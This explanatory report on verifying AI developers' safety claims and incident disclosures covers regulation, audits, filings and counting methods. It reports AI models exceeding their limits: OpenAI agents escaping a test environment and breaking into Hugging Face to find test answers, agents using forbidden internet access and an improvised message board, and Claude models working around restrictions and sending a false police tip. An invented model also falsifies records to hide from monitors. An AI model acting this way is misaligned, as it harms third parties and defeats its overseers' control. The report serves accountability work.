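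OpenAI has two public frameworks with overlapping subjects, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The latter uses terms from the new laws, such as "systemic risk" and "critical safety incident". Having two frameworks isn't deceptive in itself, and their different purposes may explain many of the differences between them. Because both are public, a checker could compare their claims today, perhaps starting with whether they require the same tests before the same release.

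### Who can do the reading

Regulators that hold the private documents are in the best position to compare claims, as long as someone has that job. The US federal government may have no one doing this for its voluntary reviews of models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that these reviews follow an unpublished framework and that various officials run them instead of a single agency. Outsiders therefore can't tell which documents the government receives or who keeps them.

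Web-page trackers can monitor public documents automatically. ConductAtlas archives companies' policies and alerts subscribers when they change. It recorded 27 changes by OpenAI in one 30-day period, so a human still has to pick out the important ones. A tracker normally receives only the version of a page that the company's server sends it. To detect a server that sends different text to different visitors, the tracker should download each document from several countries and networks at about the same time and compare the hashes.

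Auditors and embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab, may be able to read the private versions. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Evaluators could also compare a report with the raw records behind it. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the head of FAR.AI suggests checking companies' claims against transcripts and evaluation logs. This would catch a false result that Tarnfield repeated in every document. When the article appeared in September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said exactly what access evaluators would get.

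What evaluators may publish is in dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that information the labs consider secret can also be important for judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

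Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators. Whether this contradicts Amodei's statement depends on what the approval covers. Anthropic could check a report for trade secrets without changing its findings, but a right to block a finding would be editorial control.

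Evaluators can avoid part of this dispute by negotiating the right to publish the number and type of mismatches. For Heron, a notice could read: "We compared model report 1.0 with transparency report 1.0 and found one contradiction, one version change that affects a threshold, and two smaller differences." It contains no prompts, model details or plans, so Tarnfield would have trouble calling it a trade secret. The notice should include the hashes of both documents, and the evaluator should be free to send the full list of mismatches to regulators.

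Employees may notice a mismatch before anyone else. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, they can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advice from the company's internal safety group, with some limits for highly sensitive material. They can compare this with what the company publishes and report possible violations internally. But a written policy may not be enough. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

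If the AI Office already has both of Tarnfield's reports, an employee who wants to blow the whistle can tell the office which two pages to compare instead of leaking a document. This reveals less confidential information and is probably safer for the employee, although legal protections differ from place to place.

### Share filings as a third version

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A share filing describes the company's business and risks to investors, so it is a third account to compare with those given to regulators and the public. In the United States, investors can also sue over materially false or misleading statements in a filing, a power that outside monitors lack under the state AI laws.

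Companies write these documents for different reasons. A filing's list of risks protects the company from lawsuits, so it may be franker about possible failures than a system card. Its growth sections are meant to attract buyers and may be more optimistic. An investor should compare both parts with the safety documents.

Anthropic's pause pledge is a good place to start. The index urges the company to reverse the weakening of this pledge in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An investor could check whether the filing describes a safety pause as a commitment, an option or merely a risk to revenue, and whether the policy describes it the same way. The investor could also compare any claim in the filing that outside evaluators are independent with the evaluators' right to publish.

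Many mismatches will come from cautious legal wording. Suppose Tarnfield warns in its filing that "our tests may fail to detect dangerous abilities" and promises in its framework to test every model for them. Both can be true, because a company can run every test and still miss something. But if the filing says Tarnfield released Heron before finishing the pathogen test, and the transparency report says the company finished every test first, one of the statements is false.

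An investor should compare a filing with the versions of the safety documents that were current on the filing date. Anthropic revises some of its documents every few weeks, so a difference between an October filing and a December web page may only mean that the page changed after the filing.

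## Check incident records for omissions

Suppose Heron, a model made by the fictional developer Tarnfield, breaks into another company's server and nobody at Tarnfield writes it down. Then there is no text to hash and nothing for monitors to compare. But the other company's server recorded the login, Tarnfield's network recorded the outgoing traffic, and Tarnfield's security software may have raised an alert. A checker can look for these traces, compare the number of incidents Tarnfield reports to different audiences, and ask Tarnfield to sign statements that would be false if it had left something out.

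### When a developer must report

Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. Only China and the EU had adopted it by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the New York deadlines in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

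| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | concludes that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
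| Anonymised annual totals | From 2027 | From 2028 | Not required |

The EU deadline depends on the harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

A Californian report needs only the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's own use of the model. The EU code also requires the chain of events and a root cause analysis, though the analysis can come after the first report. Signatories then update the EU AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

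All these deadlines start when the developer learns about an incident, so a company that never examines its records may never trigger one. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may still have had procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, including protocols specific to AI safety.

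Outsiders can't simply ask the states whether a developer filed a report, because New York exempts incident reports from public disclosure, as California does.

### The same event can count in one place and not in another

The California Legislature defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, which leads to death or injury.
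- A catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The table applies this definition and the EU code's list of harms to four invented events.

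| Event | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Heron breaks into a hospital's computers and causes a serious breach, but nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Report within 5 days |
| Thieves copy Heron's weights, but nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A user dies after following Heron's medical advice | Probably no report | Report within 10 days |
| During routine work, Heron falsifies its activity records to hide from Tarnfield's monitors | Report within 15 days if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably no report |

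Tarnfield could therefore be honest and still file three reports with the EU and one with California, all about different events. A checker who compared only the totals would accuse it of hiding two incidents from California, and would miss that the EU received no report of the event California was told about.

The EU rules are also less clear than the code's deadlines suggest. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights. It doesn't list cyberattacks separately, so a company could argue that a break-in with little damage doesn't qualify. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents won't settle this because, according to the law firm Freshfields, it covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

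Tarnfield should keep one register of all unexpected events, including those it thinks it doesn't have to report. For each event, it should record which authorities it told, when, and why it didn't tell the others. An auditor can then judge the reasons. A reason such as "Nobody was injured, so California's definition doesn't apply" is easy to check against the facts.

### Require a statement even when nothing happened

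SB 53 and the incident section of the EU code require a report only when something happens. If a regulator receives nothing from Tarnfield for six months, it can't tell whether the company had no incidents, failed to notice one or kept one secret.

A periodic statement removes some of this doubt. Every three months, a named executive signs a numbered incident statement and enters it in the log, even if there were no incidents. Everyone can then see if statement 8 is missing. If Tarnfield had an incident and denies it in statement 8, the company has made a false claim instead of just staying silent.

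The wording matters a great deal. After the hospital break-in, Tarnfield could probably state truthfully that it had "no critical safety incidents" under California's definition. The statement should therefore ask about plain events:

| Question | Tarnfield's answer in statement 7 |
|---|---|
| Did a model enter a network, account or website without permission? | Yes, 2 cases |
| Did a model evade or disable monitoring? | None found |
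| Did an outsider get access to model weights? | None found |
| Did anyone outside the company report harm by a model? | Yes, 1 case |
| How many cases are still under investigation? | 4 |
| Do any earlier statements need correcting? | Add 1 case to statement 5 |

The last two rows let an honest company admit uncertainty. Without them, Tarnfield would have to either report a suspicion as fact or leave it out. An executive who fears punishment for every late discovery also has a reason not to look for old incidents.

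The statement should also describe the search behind it. "None found" means much more if Tarnfield searched three months of outgoing network traffic and asked every team that runs models than if nobody looked. The executive's signature is useful partly because it gives one person a reason to ask around the company.

Tarnfield should number each case when an engineer first opens it, not when managers decide it is serious. If the register goes from case 41 to case 43, an auditor can ask for case 42. The company should also log a hash of the register with each statement, so that it can't later insert a case and claim the case was there all along. Neither measure can reveal an incident for which nobody opened a case.

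A lab that falsely answers "no" when asked whether a model has evaded monitoring could well violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a false answer about a minor complaint might not. A regulator who wants to penalize every false answer would need a broader rule.

### Reconcile the lab's count with the regulators' totals

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report combines incidents from all developers, so nobody can look up Tarnfield's total in it.

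Suppose Tarnfield has published four incidents that meet California's definition. One rival has published three, another has published two, and no other developer has published any, so the public total is nine.

| State's total | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Developers told the state about two incidents that they didn't publish | Reports from the public, or incidents left over from last year |
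| 9 | The totals agree | An unpublished incident at one company and an unfiled one at another cancel out |
| 7 | Developers didn't file two published incidents | The office hasn't reviewed them yet |
| 0 | The office has reviewed none of the nine | A backlog, or reports filed under federal rules |

A total of zero is the most informative because it means every developer's count is zero. A total of 11 shows that the public lists are missing something, but not which developer's list is incomplete.

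The office counts incidents it has reviewed since its last report, not incidents that happened during the year. It must review developers' reports, but SB 53 sets no deadline, so an incident in December could easily appear in the following year's total.

Developers may also be able to report incidents under federal rules instead of to California. The office can designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, even if they don't require a report to California. A developer that chooses this route has to inform the office, but its incidents could then be missing from the state's total.

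EU reports cause a different counting problem, because a signatory may include several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting deadline. Tarnfield might list five incidents on its website but file only one report in Brussels, so a checker should count incidents instead of reports.

California could make the comparison much easier by sending each developer a numbered receipt for every report it files. If Tarnfield's latest receipt is number 5, it has filed five reports, and an auditor can ask to see all of them. Tarnfield could state the number in its periodic statement and allow the office to confirm it, without revealing anything about the incidents.

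The office already knows who sent each report, so it could also compare Tarnfield's reports with the incidents Tarnfield lists on its website. This seems more useful than asking outsiders to draw conclusions from anonymised totals. SB 53 doesn't require the office to make this comparison.

### Estimate how many incidents both lists miss

Suppose that Tarnfield lists 12 incidents for the year. Security researchers, journalists and affected companies list nine, and six incidents appear on both lists.

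The calculation that estimated how many claims two readers had missed works here too. The outsiders found half of Tarnfield's 12 incidents, so their nine are probably about half of the total:

Estimated total = 12 × 9 / 6 = 18

The two lists contain 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different incidents, so an estimated three are on neither list. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

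The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives 17.6 incidents with a standard error of about 2.4, so anything from 15 to 22 is plausible. Matching errors add to the uncertainty. If a checker treats one shared incident as two separate ones, the overlap falls to five and the estimate rises from 18 to almost 22.

A bigger problem, as with overlooked claims, is that both lists tend to miss the same incidents. Tarnfield and outsiders will probably both list an incident where a model takes down a popular website, but both may miss one where a model quietly reads a file it shouldn't. The incidents on both lists are then mostly the obvious ones, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

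The next table shows how far off the estimate can be. In its example, there are 30 real incidents. Tarnfield lists 80% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the quiet ones, while outsiders list 70% and 10%. The figures are averages, so some aren't whole numbers.

| | Real incidents | Tarnfield's list | Outsiders' list | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
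| Quiet | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The totals are again 12, 9 and 6, so the formula still gives 18 incidents, three of them missing. In fact, 15 are missing, and nearly all of those are quiet.

Estimating the two types of incident separately would fix this in theory. But the lists share an average of only 0.4 quiet incidents, so they will often share none, and the formula then divides by zero. A checker with lists this short should treat 18 as a probable minimum and investigate how quiet incidents come to light.

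The lists must also be independent. If Tarnfield waits for the outsiders' list and copies all nine incidents into its own list of 12, the formula gives 12 × 9 / 9 = 12, and no incidents appear to be missing. To guard against this, both sides should log a salted hash of their lists before either publishes. Conversely, if researchers publish only incidents that Tarnfield has not disclosed, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

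### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to find the answers to a hacking test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives enough dates to reconstruct much of who knew what:

| Date | What people knew |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as forbidden internet access. |
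| 27 June | Staff on call traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test and decided not to stop it. |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI took it offline. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not yet noticed. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. |
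| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

OpenAI went public one day after making the connection. This doesn't look like an attempt to hide the break-in, but the company had missed earlier warnings. OpenAI writes that leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand how significant the agents' communication in early July was. It also admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

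In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally and described the findings as preliminary, but it didn't mention the June alert. On 28 July, the company added that the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services. A checker who stopped at the July statement would have missed the alert, which appears in the August technical report and in the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

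Most of these dates come from OpenAI, but outsiders can confirm some of them. Hugging Face knows when OpenAI contacted it, and the software company JFrog should have the vulnerability report that OpenAI sent on 6 July. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research also assessed the models' behaviour.

It is unclear whether the EU heard about the breach in time. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to 高's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office.

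Both accounts could be true. The AI Office has to keep companies' information confidential, so it may have known something that members of parliament didn't. OpenAI could also have published its blog post before giving notice and still met the EU code's five-day deadline. If it became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, it had until 25 July. To judge whether OpenAI was late, a checker needs the date of the notice.

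In September, independent security researchers reported another case, in which OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal incident report.

The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had performed harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted attack. If OpenAI is right, it may have had no duty to report. Euractiv suggests that the company interprets "serious incident" narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

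### Anthropic's models and the Philadelphia police

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests, Axios reported. Anthropic said three organisations were affected. A company's incident records can therefore omit incidents simply because nobody has searched the old logs.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

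In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Someone, or perhaps a filter, marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

That delay includes the time before Anthropic noticed the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Taking long to notice the tip suggests weak monitoring, while a long delay after that needs an explanation, which might be an investigation, a legal review or an attempt to keep the matter quiet. The two-month figure doesn't separate these periods, so it can't show concealment.

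The tip probably didn't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and it posed no catastrophic risk. It doesn't clearly fit the EU code's list of harms either. Anthropic could perhaps have followed these rules without telling any regulator, even though false information in a murder inquiry matters to the police. The tip might also have gone unreported under the plain question about entering websites without permission, because anyone may use a public tip form. A periodic statement should therefore also cover whether a model sent false information to a real person or organisation.

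The police had the tip all along but had no way to know that an AI model had sent it. Anthropic was better placed to find it, by searching its models' outgoing traffic. An auditor could test a company's register the same way, by picking 200 connections from test environments to outside websites, reading what the models sent and checking whether the register includes every case it should. A single missing case would justify a larger search.

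### What regulators have asked since

The European Commission's first formal requests to developers, in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the cyberattacks.

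Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient. Insufficient documents may contain an omission, or they may just lack the detail an investigator needs.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The AI Office can compare the number of incidents each company gives with its public list and with the reports in the Office's own files. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves.

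Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, a company could leave such an incident out of its EU filings without breaking the Act.

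The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI violated consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

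The FTC can investigate deceptive practices whether or not an event meets California's or the EU's definition of an incident. Its investigators can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff wrote at the time. To find out whether someone concealed an incident, they should ask for the first alert, the messages about who to tell, and any draft from which someone removed a mention of the incident. A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the documents could just as well show that the staff who saw the early signs didn't understand them.
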